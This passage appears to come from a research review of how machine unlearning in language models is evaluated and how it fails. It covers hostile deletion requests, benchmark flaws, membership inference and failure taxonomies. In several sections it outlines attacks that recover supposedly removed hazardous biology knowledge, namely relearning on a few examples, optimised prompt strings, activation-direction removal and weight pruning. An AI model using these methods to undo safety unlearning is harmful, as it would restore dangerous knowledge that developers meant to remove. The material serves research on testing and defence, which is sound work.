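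The best evidence that the choice of requests matters is a comparison with an equal number of random requests. Across both models, both methods and all three areas, the chosen requests lowered the grades of the hidden targets by 0.331 on average and those of unrelated subjects by 0.082. Random requests lowered them by 0.052 and 0.027 respectively. Li and colleagues warn that they matched the two sets of requests by size, not by how thoroughly the model forgot them, so stronger unlearning may explain part of the difference. Honest users could cause the same kind of harm by accident, but judging by the results for random requests, it would usually be much milder.

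These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that forgetting did not spread even between facts about the same author. But Kim and colleagues used invented authors and taught the models about them through fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues used subjects that the models already knew from their original training. Overlap inside a model also need not match what people consider related. Names in the chosen requests shared few letters with the hidden targets and were only moderately similar in meaning, so a reviewer looking for suspiciously related requests would miss many of them.

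Weakening the unlearning does not solve this, because in these experiments the intended forgetting and the hidden damage rose and fell together. Li and colleagues instead propose a defence that keeps the unlearning step unchanged and adds steps before and after it. The provider keeps a list of subjects to protect and, when a request arrives, measures which of them overlap with the requested subjects in the model's representations. After unlearning, the provider trains the model to answer questions about those subjects again, while continuing to suppress the requested ones and pushing the representations of the two groups apart.

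Restoring a protected subject could easily revive a requested one, since they overlap. The defence therefore compares the gradient g_V that would restore the protected subject with the gradient g_U that would restore the requested one. If they point partly the same way, it uses

g_V − [(g_V · g_U) ÷ ‖g_U‖²]·g_U

which removes the shared part. With g_V = (3, 4) and g_U = (1, 0), for instance, the product is 3, and the corrected gradient is (0, 4). To a first approximation, a step in that direction helps the protected subject and leaves the requested one where it was.

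In practice the separation is incomplete. The defence restored most of the hidden targets' grades, but for general facts it also raised the requested subjects' grades from 0.294 to 0.585, undoing 54 per cent of their removal. For demographic groups it undid 22 per cent. The reversals were much smaller in Qwen, where unlearning had removed less.

The defence also protects only what is on the list. In the experiments every hidden target was on it, but a real provider would have to guess in advance what an attacker might want to damage. Since the provider can't tell hostile requests from honest ones, it has to apply the same repair to both. A person who makes an honest request could then get a weaker deletion because their name overlaps, inside the model, with a subject on the list.

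## Which reported successes and failures come from the test?

Unlearning can appear to have failed because the model learned the answers from the test itself, or appear to have succeeded because the questions were too narrow to elicit the knowledge that remained. Researchers have found both errors in widely used tests.

### When the test supplies the answers

Relearning can restore a score very quickly. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues took a model that RMU had brought down to 29.9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and trained it on five examples from the retain set. Its score rose to 62.4 per cent, close to the original model's 64.4. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that attacks of this kind may put new information into a model instead of uncovering information it still had.

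To test this, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, so it could not have learned about these authors. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on questions about other invented authors. The authors are unrelated, so in theory training on some should not have helped the model answer questions about others.

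Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to misleading correlations in the data. GPT-4 wrote all the profiles, so they probably share patterns, such as a link between an author's surname and birthplace, that a model can learn from some authors and apply to the rest. The experiment also does not rule out that Phi-1.5 became better at multiple-choice questions in general. Its score rose on people it had never learned about, so a researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

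The objection is weaker against Łucki and colleagues' result, because five examples can teach a model only a little. It also doesn't overturn the relearning experiments that included a reference model without the knowledge. In Yoon and colleagues' work, the retrained reference model could not name a single forgotten author after the same training. The objection matters most for experiments that have no such reference model, as is usual with WMDP.

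Attacks that leave the weights alone raise a similar doubt. In one, an automated search finds a string of 100 tokens that makes the unlearned model more likely to answer correctly when the string comes before a question. Łucki and colleagues optimised such strings on fewer than ten questions and reached nearly 55 per cent on WMDP's biology test. Feng and colleagues compare the information in that result with the amount that a string can hold, given a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

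answers to 55 per cent of 1,300 questions: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

one string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers. But this shows only that there is room for them. The correct options for ten questions amount to 20 bits at most, so the search had no direct access to the answers to the other thousand or more. They would have had to come from a model. (The search did use the original model's activations as well as the unlearned model's, which leaves one possible route.)

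In a second, more direct test of the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the biology test until it had memorised the questions, then used seven of them to optimise a string on that copy. When they gave the string to the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The copy had learned the answers, so the string may have carried some of them across. It may also have helped a small model to use knowledge it already had, or simply to handle the format. The experiment did not include a string optimised on unrelated questions, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

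### One model, several verdicts

Feng and colleagues have stronger evidence that results depend on the format of the question. There are at least two reasonable ways to score a multiple-choice test. One shows the model all four options and checks which letter it considers most probable. The other leaves the options out and calculates, for the text of each answer a,

(1/|a|) · log P(a | question)

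where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. The highest value counts as the model's choice.

When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy on the biology questions largely returned to its original level when measured by the first method but stayed lower by the second, particularly after NPO. The optimised string produced a similar gap, with accuracy of 53.9 per cent when the model chose a letter and 26.3 per cent when it had to produce the answer. Those two figures are hard to compare without the original model's score in each format, because guessing a letter scores 25 per cent on average and guessing a written answer scores almost nothing.

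The format of the training text mattered too. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with scientific papers, then fine-tuned each on retain data in both formats. The models usually recovered the unlearned knowledge with fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know which format the developer used could therefore choose a different one and wrongly conclude that the method is robust.

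They also searched for the shortest prompt that would make the model give a particular answer, using 100 questions from each WMDP subject. They counted a search as successful if the prompt was below a set length. The table compares success on the biology questions with that of the original model.

| What counts as giving the answer | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
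| The right letter is more probable than any other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes out the right answer | Lower | Higher |

By the last measure, NPO made the answers easier to extract than before unlearning, but another summary of the same task, the adversarial compression ratio, suggests they became harder to extract. This ratio is the length of an answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, so a high ratio suggests memorisation. NPO lowered the median ratio on the biology questions from 2.50 to 1.58.

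Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and should cover the ways people will actually use it. They recommend that researchers set and publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, and report leakage across several formats. They also recommend testing for memorisation. If an unlearned model has still memorised a passage, the unlearning has failed, but the absence of memorisation proves little because a model can know a fact without having memorised any sentence about it.

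The experiments used few methods and only academic benchmarks, so they show that flawed tests exist, but not how many published failures are false. Feng and colleagues' advice on formats is also hard to reconcile with their doubts about the optimised string. They treat the string's poor result in written answers as a reason to doubt that the knowledge is present, yet they also say that a model has not unlearned information if it can reveal that information in any format. These positions are consistent only if the tester first rules out that the attack supplied the answer.

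### Benchmarks that were too easy to pass

Researchers found false successes earlier. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 82 per cent judged unlearning by separate sets of forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 per cent. When they made small changes to the questions, without trying to trick the model, some of the reported successes disappeared.

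On WMDP, RMU had seemed to leave general knowledge almost untouched. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. The original model's accuracy generally rose, but the RMU model's fell by 28 per cent overall, and a version with extra training for robustness did worse than guessing in every subject they reported.

One test on TOFU asked about a forgotten author and a retained one in the same prompt. A model trained to refuse declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and then corrupts the model's input, missed the forbidden question and gave the forgotten name. Both methods had done well when the questions were asked separately. Gradient ascent had scored lower on the standard test, but its performance was unusually stable on the paired questions, an advantage the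 standard test could not reveal.

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a program can pass a benchmark without any unlearning. Nearly every item in TOFU contains its author's full name in the question or the answer. The researchers wrote a filter that replaces the model's output with a refusal whenever it finds one of the forgotten names. It blocked all the forgotten questions in the two smaller tasks and 99.7 per cent in the largest, and it blocked no retained ones. It missed only one item, which gave just a surname. The filter would not pass TOFU's own forget-quality test, but many papers report simpler measures.

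ECO's original result on WMDP was caused by a line that the testing software added before each question to name its topic. The retained topics often contained the word "college" and the hazardous ones did not, and ECO's classifier had learned to rely on this difference. Without the line, the classifier's accuracy was 37 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Automatic scores can also be low when a reader would immediately see the correct answer in the response. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU, a question about what language an author usually writes in. Unlearning had cut the probability of the reference answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the response still contained the key word, "English". Most words in a reference sentence don't carry the fact being tested, so a model can lose nearly all the overlap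 and still state the fact. However, English is an easy guess, so this example is better evidence of a flaw in the scores than of surviving knowledge.

Later benchmarks have fixed some of these problems. BLUR made paired questions and swapped options part of a standard test. O'Brien and colleagues removed WMDP questions that a model could answer from the options alone. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for the three main benchmarks, reworded TOFU's test questions because the originals were identical to the training questions. It also added new fictitious authors, so that membership tests could use examples the model had not seen, and replaced TOFU's models with newer ones. Gupta and colleagues' adversarial study of August 2026 varied the wording much more, but it didn't score a model that had never learned about the authors, so it risked the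 opposite error of reporting a failure to unlearn where there was none.

The basic division remains. OpenUnlearning still tests forgetting and retention on separate questions, and Dorna and colleagues say that this design needs more scrutiny.

### Leakage that averages hide

Membership inference can also make failed unlearning look successful. The usual test applies one rule to every example, such as "if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.9, it was trained on this photograph". *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that fitting a separate rule to each example detects much more of the data that unlearning was supposed to remove.

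Their test, U-LiRA, works as follows for a single photograph:

1. Train many models on data that includes the photograph, then apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Train an equal number of models without it.
3. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
4. Fit a bell curve to the results from the unlearned models and another to the results from the models that never had the photograph.
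5. Make the same measurement on the model under test, and compare the heights of the two curves at that value.

If f_u and f_n are the heights of the "unlearned" and "never trained" curves, the estimated chance that the photograph was in the training data is

f_u ÷ (f_u + f_n)

A result of one half means that the tester can't tell. Good unlearning should give about one half for every forgotten example.

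An invented example shows why averages miss so much. Suppose models that never saw an easy photograph typically give its label a probability of 0.95, and models that unlearned it give 0.75. For a hard photograph, the figures are 0.30 and 0.50. Both groups average 0.625, so comparing their averages shows no difference. On the converted scale, however, the easy photograph's two curves are centred at 2.94 and 1.10. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model under test gives a probability of 0.75, the estimated chance of membership is 99.9 per cent. For the hard photograph, a probability of 0.50 gives 81 per cent.

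In this case the unlearned model recognises the easy photograph less well than a model that was never trained on it, and this difference reveals that the photograph was in the original training data. Untraining aims for a model that could have come from retraining without the photograph, so recognising it too poorly is as much a failure as recognising it too well.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on half of CIFAR-10, and made each one forget 40 different sets of 200 images from one class. They used half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned models to build the curves and attacked the other half. Before unlearning, the best average test and U-LiRA both identified members with an accuracy above 78 per cent, where guessing gives 50. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, the average test's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, but U-LiRA's was still two to three times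 as far above guessing as the average test's. The two tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the average test, which needs less compute, may be enough for choosing between methods, though it understates the risk to any one person.

U-LiRA also showed that every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. NegGrad+, the form of gradient difference mentioned earlier, made nearly 70 per cent of the retained images easier to identify, probably because more training on them encourages memorisation.

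The researchers repeated the test on Google's PaLM 2 language model. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones containing random characters, private details or false answers, then unlearned one invented type at a time. U-LiRA was at least 80 per cent accurate on every type except the random characters. When the unlearning method was further training on the retained data, the random characters were hardest to identify after two passes. By the tenth pass they were as easy to identify as before unlearning, because the model was assigning them too low a probability.

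As a remedy, Hayes and colleagues stopped gradient ascent on each random string when its probability reached that of an unseen string, but U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75 per cent. After they stopped, the string's probability often kept falling because the updates for other strings affected it too.

U-LiRA requires a tester to know the training method, have similar data and train a great many models. Few real attackers could do that, and for a large language model the test is practical only if the data to be forgotten was introduced during fine-tuning. The single bell curve fitted to an example's scores can also be wrong, for instance when an unlearning method leaves those scores in two separate clusters. A good result on U-LiRA therefore does not prove that no better attack exists.

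### Testing the metrics

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B that they had trained for the purpose. Half were trained on facts about 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, given as question-and-answer pairs, biographies or reworded text, and the other half on similar material without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that a random model from the first group scores higher on it than a random model from the second, so it is 1 for a perfect metric and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

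They then took about 400 unlearned models and set aside any that had lost more than 20 per cent of their general ability or that the metric did not count as having forgotten. For the rest, they measured robustness to relearning:

rise in the retrained reference's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score

with a maximum of 1. If training on the forget set raises the reference by 0.2 and the unlearned model by 0.4, the result is 0.5, and the metric's earlier low reading was misleading. Robustness to quantisation compares the score before and after rounding the weights to four bits, again with a maximum of 1. (The paper apparently prints this fraction upside down, which would reward the jump it is supposed to penalise.)

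| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

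Extraction strength did best overall, followed by exact memorisation, the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the preceding tokens. A version of the truth ratio, the quantity behind TOFU's forget quality, best separated models with the knowledge from models without it, but its low readings often did not last when the models were trained again. Membership inference also separated the two groups well but was among the worst under quantisation, so passing that test alone is weak evidence of unlearning.

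The robustness columns depend on the unlearning methods as well as the metrics. If most methods only suppress information, any metric that relies on the model's outputs will start low and jump later. Better methods would make the same metrics look more robust. All the results also come from one small model and from facts it learned by fine-tuning. Extraction strength suits TOFU because the model has memorised whole sentences, but it may work less well on WMDP, where the knowledge comes from many texts that word it differently.

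Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods, and their results show why more forgetting isn't always better. On their forgetting scale, where a higher score means less knowledge, the retrained reference scored 0.31. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting but 0.003 out of 1 for privacy, which was measured using membership inference. NPO scored 0.52 for forgetting and 0.06 for privacy. SimNPO came closest to the reference in forgetting, at 0.32, and had the best privacy score, 0.63. Ranking the methods by forgetting alone would put gradient difference first. Dorna and colleagues found that other ways of combining the scores also changed the order considerably.

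### What a control changes

Suppose an unlearned model scores 25 per cent on a set of four-choice questions, and 60 per cent after further training on the subject. The 35-point gain may come from knowledge that was still hidden in the model, or from what the further training taught it. To distinguish the two, a researcher gives the same training to a reference model that was never trained on the subject and also starts at 25 per cent.

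If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of s means it knows (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. By this formula, the unlearned model knows 47 per cent of them after training.

| Reference after the same training | Answers the reference knows | Extra answers the unlearned model knows |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 7% | 40% |

If the reference model reaches 58 per cent, the training taught nearly everything that the unlearned model seemed to recover. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so chance can easily produce a gap of two. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that unlearning failed, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone either, because training that teaches both models most of the answers would hide any difference between them. Shorter training, or a test on facts that the training leaves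 out, might still reveal a difference.

If the reference reaches only 30 per cent, new learning explains about five of the 35 points. The other 30 must come from something the unlearned model had and the reference lacked. If the two models are otherwise alike, the information most likely survived unlearning. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, RMU's rebound on the cybersecurity questions was nearly as large, and the held-out questions partly served as a reference.

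The reference should have the same size and training as the unlearned model, apart from the forgotten material, because a weaker model might stay at 30 per cent just because it learns slowly. Researchers can rarely afford such a reference for a large model, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes, but they have substitutes. They can add the facts by fine-tuning and keep a copy that never had them, though Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added this way are easier to remove than those learned in the original training. They can also use a model older than the facts, as Feng and colleagues did, or one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*.

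Both models also need the same training budget, meaning the same examples, number of updates and step size, and the same amount of searching for a good attack. If scores vary randomly by about five points from run to run, the best of twenty independent runs will be about nine points above the average. A researcher who tries twenty settings on the unlearned model and one on the reference could mistake this chance difference for recovered knowledge.

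To compare how well unlearning methods withstand relearning, researchers need to start with models that have forgotten the same amount. Suppose one method lowers a model's score to 40 per cent, another lowers it to 25, and both models reach 55 after relearning. The first method looks twice as durable because its model regained 15 points rather than 30, but that model had forgotten less to begin with. The models should also be equally fluent before relearning, so that the test doesn't count improved fluency as recovered knowledge.

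Finally, the researcher should test every model in several formats, including multiple choice, the probability the model assigns to the answer's text, and freely written replies. The tests should also cover other languages, since Qiu and colleagues cite several studies in which unlearning in one language did not carry over to others. Scoring the original model and the reference in each format shows how models perform with and without the information. If an unlearned model does much better than the reference in even one format after the same treatment, it probably still contains the information.

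## How have these failures been sorted into categories?

A controlled test can show that unlearning failed without showing what kind of failure it was. Researchers have proposed several sets of categories, but they don't all sort the same thing. One sorts methods by what their designers hoped to achieve, another grades results by how deeply the forgetting reaches into the model, and a third describes the damage.

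### Sorting methods by intention

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, divides methods into those that aim to remove information and those that aim only to suppress it. The removal class contains gradient ascent and its variants, including NPO, and task arithmetic, in which a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. The suppression class is larger and includes refusal training, training on wrong answers, prompt-based methods, RMU, pruning and output filters.

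The division between removal and suppression is meant to help people choose a method that suits their purpose, such as complying with a data protection law or blocking harmful answers. But Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent, the main removal method, in practice suppresses information rather than removing it.

Part of their evidence comes from earlier work, partly by the same researchers, on three groups of TOFU questions: forgotten, retained and never seen. After unlearning, the activations for retained and never-seen questions stayed close together, while those for forgotten questions formed a separate cluster. The model had learned to recognise questions about the forgotten authors, and the methods that produced the most effective forgetting tended to separate the groups most clearly. This is good evidence that untraining failed, because a retrained model should not separate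 forgotten authors from unseen ones, but it is weaker evidence that the answers remained in the model, since a model can recognise a question without having the answer.

A method's intended effect is also a poor guide to how long forgetting lasts. Pruning is classed as suppression, yet in Chen and colleagues' relearning experiment the two pruning methods resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO. Ren and colleagues also class any unlearning done through LoRA as suppression, whatever the loss, because LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Gradient ascent therefore changes class when run through LoRA. But a developer can merge the added weights into the original ones before releasing the model, and then nobody can recover the original model by leaving out the added weights.

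### Sorting results by depth

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, the July 2026 survey, grades unlearning by its result rather than its aim. It pairs each of its three levels with the kind of attacker that level meaningfully defends against.

| Level | State of the model | Attacker it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | It no longer gives the target answers to ordinary prompts | Can only send prompts, and doesn't search systematically for one that works |
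| Representation-level attenuation | Its internal traces of the target are weaker but not gone | Also knows the model's design or how it was unlearned; recovery is harder but still possible |
| True forgetting | Its outputs and internals match those of a model retrained without the forget set | Has the weights, gradients and activations |

The survey also sets a minimum level for each threat: suppression for copyrighted text, attenuation for personal information, and true forgetting for hazardous knowledge.

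Of the 22 methods the survey grades, 19 reach only the first level, three approach the second, and none reaches the third. Two of those three use differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence a model during training, so a developer can't apply it to a model that is already trained. Because most of the methods share the lowest level, the scale does little to help a developer choose between them.

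The survey's strongest evidence for these low grades comes from Łucki and colleagues' attacks on models that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without changing any weights, they removed certain directions from a model's activations and raised its accuracy to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning. They also found that between 0.9 and 2.4 per cent of the weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning, and that pruning them raised hazardous-knowledge scores by at least ten percentage points for every method they tested.

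The match between levels and attackers is less convincing. The survey lists relearning among the attacks available to the middle attacker, who knows about the model's structure but doesn't have its weights. But relearning requires the ability to train the model, a separate kind of access that a customer of a fine-tuning service may have without seeing the weights.

The top level has a more serious problem, because it defines success as untraining. In the earlier example of fifty virology passages, the retrained reference model still contains virology knowledge, so a model could reach "true forgetting" and still answer every hazardous question. The survey's claim that this level holds against every attacker is also too strong for hazardous knowledge, because an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model on the subject.

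### Sorting results by damage

In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) sort failures by what happened to the model. They studied CLIP, a type of model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They created about 60,000 image-caption pairs that link 774 invented people to private details such as phone numbers and blood types. They then trained two models from scratch on about 400 million ordinary pairs, and included the private pairs for only one of them.

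The forget set contains everything about some of the people and half the facts about others. Selvas-Sala and colleagues withhold the remaining private pairs from the unlearning methods and use them to measure collateral damage. From the results, they describe three types of failure: wrecking the model, forgetting too broadly, and forgetting too little.

The table shows their main results. For retrieval, the model ranks 2,001 captions for each image, and the score is the average of 1 divided by the correct caption's rank. Similarity, from −1 to 1, measures how closely the model associates an image with its correct caption. ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, measures general ability.

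| Model or method | Retrieval, forget set | Similarity, forget set | Similarity, held-out facts about the same people | ImageNet accuracy | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 63.8% | |
| Never saw private data | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 63.3% | |
| Generic captions | 0.055 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 62.9% | Too little |
| Shuffled captions | 0.004 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 54.8% | Wrecked |
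| Direct similarity minimisation | 0.001 | −0.429 | −0.425 | 61.5% | Wrecked and too broad |
| Negative gradient | 0.009 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 63.0% | Too broad |
| Fine-tuning | 0.003 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 63.8% | Unclear |
| Descent to Delete | 0.008 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 64.4% | Unclear |
| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 63.8% | Unclear |
| DELETE | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 63.2% | Too broad |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 63.4% | Too broad |

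DELETE and CLIPErase show flaws on the held-out facts, though both would look almost perfect on a test of forgetting and general ability alone. Selvas-Sala and colleagues treat forgetting as too broad when similarity on the forget set drops below 0.142, the level of the model that never saw the private data.

That threshold understates the problem. With every method, similarity fell by almost the same amount for held-out facts as for facts in the forget set. VLUnlearn scored above the threshold but was just as indiscriminate, and so was the generic-captions method, which supposedly failed only by forgetting too little. The drop was nearly the same even for people who were absent from the forget set. However, a drop in average similarity doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge was lost. If all similarities fall together, the model can still rank the right caption first, and the researchers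 report no retrieval scores for the held-out facts.

The types also describe particular models better than they describe methods. Direct similarity minimisation, which pushes images and their true captions apart, produces all three types of failure as training continues. After the equivalent of one pass through the forget data, retrieval was still 0.087 and ImageNet accuracy had not fallen, so the model had forgotten too little. After five passes it had forgotten far too broadly, and after 20 its ImageNet accuracy was down to 46.9 per cent. Other methods were more stable. For example, the generic-captions method, which retrains the model on the same images with harmless captions, never reached the forgetting target at any learning rate the researchers tried.

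As a further check, they ran four of the nine methods on the model that had never been trained on the private data. There was no private data to remove, so a safe method should have left the model unchanged.

| Method | Similarity, forget set | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.142 | 63.3% |
| Generic captions | 0.147 | 62.6% |
| Shuffled captions | 0.185 | 60.6% |
| Direct similarity minimisation | −0.371 | 61.1% |
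| Negative gradient | −0.114 | 62.9% |

Direct similarity minimisation lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points in this model, which did not have the private data, and by 2.3 points in the model that did. Nearly all of that damage must therefore come from the method itself rather than from removing information. Shuffling captions lowered accuracy by 2.7 points in this model and 9.0 points in the other, so its damage depended much more on what the model had learned.

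The check also shows that the types are loosely defined. The main paper describes shuffled captions as catastrophically damaging, but the supplement discusses the method under "low-risk methods". The supplement also moves negative gradient to a more severe type, from too broad to catastrophic. Neither document sets numerical limits that would settle either case.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model passes every test, but the forgotten answers return when the developer quantises it. Ren and colleagues classify methods by their aim, so this failure would not change a method's class. They mention quantisation only as a practical problem for deployment. The depth scheme handles this case better, since the returning answers show that the model had reached only the first level. But its levels describe attackers, and here the developer undid the unlearning by accident while trying to save memory.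 SALMUBench does not cover the case because it tests the model immediately after unlearning, though its creators suggest a relearning test as future work.

A collapsed model is harder to place in the depth scheme. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites an experiment in which gradient ascent on Harry Potter text drove a small model's perplexity to around 10⁷¹. Such a model no longer gives the target answers, so it meets the definition of behavioural suppression, and its activations may have changed enough to resemble the second level. Only the third level, which compares the model with a retrained one, would clearly exclude it. The intention scheme doesn't separate a collapsed model from a working one either, because a removal method produced both. SALMUBench handles this case best because it measures general ability separately from forgetting.

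A model that invents a false answer is hard to classify under any of the three. Ren and colleagues place deliberate training on wrong answers under suppression, but they note that gradient ascent, a removal method, usually makes a model invent answers on TOFU. They cite a finding by Schwarzschild and colleagues that such a model could still give the correct answer when prompted with only part of the question, so the correct answer had been hidden and not removed.

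In the depth scheme, an invented answer counts as successful suppression. It may even be compatible with true forgetting, because a retrained model might guess too. SALMUBench's models don't write answers, so the nearest equivalent would be a model that matches a face to someone else's phone number. The retrieval score records only the position of the right caption, so it can't distinguish a confident false match from no match.

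### A combined table

The table below synthesises the evidence on all these failures and is not a published scheme. Its rows show what went wrong and its columns show what exposes it. A "plain question" is asked once in the expected wording, and a "changed question" alters the prompt in any way. "Internal readings" cover the model's probabilities, activations and weights, while "changed weights" include further training, rounding and rescaling. "Untested" marks a failure that researchers have argued for, or that follows from their results, but that no experiment described here has measured.

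| What went wrong | Plain question | Changed question | Repeated sampling | Internal readings | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The target remains** | Too little forgetting; paraphrases of the forgotten text; weaker deletions after many requests | Answers return with new wording, another format or language, or the name left out | Answers that the model gives only occasionally | Intact concept vectors; contributions cancelled instead of removed; classes that a probe can still read | Relearning from other facts, similar text or retain data; return after rounding; old deletions undone by new ones |
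| **Something else was lost** | Adjacent knowledge; distant subjects; general collapse; subjects harmed by hostile requests | Harmless questions that contain forgotten terms or accompany a forbidden question; tasks with a similar form of answer (untested) | No example | Disturbed representations of retained images | Damage that training on retain data doesn't repair |
| **The change left signs or new behaviour** | Invented facts; nonsense; telltale refusals; reasoning that never ends; shifted opinions | A forgotten name that ruins an unrelated answer (untested) | No example | Detectable membership; forgotten examples that cluster apart from unseen ones | Slower relearning than in a model that never had the knowledge |
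| **The wrong target was set** | Requests that are too narrow or too broad; a forget set that covers only part of a concept; outputs that removing data doesn't prevent | Deleted facts that follow from others (untested); missing facts that the user supplies | Facts that surface too rarely to enter the forget set (untested) | Requested subjects that overlap with protected ones; influence that remains where a law requires removal (untested) | Quick learning by a model without the knowledge, when the aim was to prevent learning |

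The table has no cell for false alarms caused by a flawed test, because nothing went wrong with the model. Two cells have no examples, probably because of a gap in testing. Researchers have used repeated sampling mainly to look for answers the model was supposed to forget, but unlearning could also make a harmless answer less reliable in a way that greedy decoding would miss.

Of the hard cases, information that returns after quantisation belongs in the first row, under changed weights. Collapse belongs in the second row, under plain questions. It may also belong in the first row, because repairing a damaged model can restore the forgotten answers, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. An invented answer belongs in the third row, and also in the first if another prompt produces the true answer.

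Overlaps like these are common. A hostile deletion request, for example, sets the wrong target and also causes the loss of something else. DELETE weakened facts outside the deletion request, and it also pushed similarity on the forget set well below that of a model never trained on the data, which could reveal that a deletion took place. An evaluator should record every row that applies instead of choosing one. The most informative column entry is the simplest test that exposes the failure, because it shows how easily someone could come across it.

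A category is useful only if a test can assign cases to it. Ren and colleagues' scheme depends on the designer's intention, which evaluators cannot read from a model's weights, so they need to know which method produced the model. "True forgetting" has a definition, but confirming it requires a retrained reference model, which nobody has for a large model. SALMUBench measures its types but sets no firm boundaries between them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) sets numerical boundaries for its four classes of weight change. Exact boundaries are always somewhat arbitrary, but they ensure that two evaluators put the same model in the same class.

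The first three rows of the combined table need comparisons with other models. The row for loss of other knowledge needs a comparison with the original model, and the other two need one with a model that never had the target knowledge.

Testing the model alone can't show whether a case belongs in the fourth row. If a model forgets someone's address but still names their employer, this is a failure only if the person wanted both removed. An evaluator can tell whether the target was wrong only if the developer recorded what the request was for before carrying it out.
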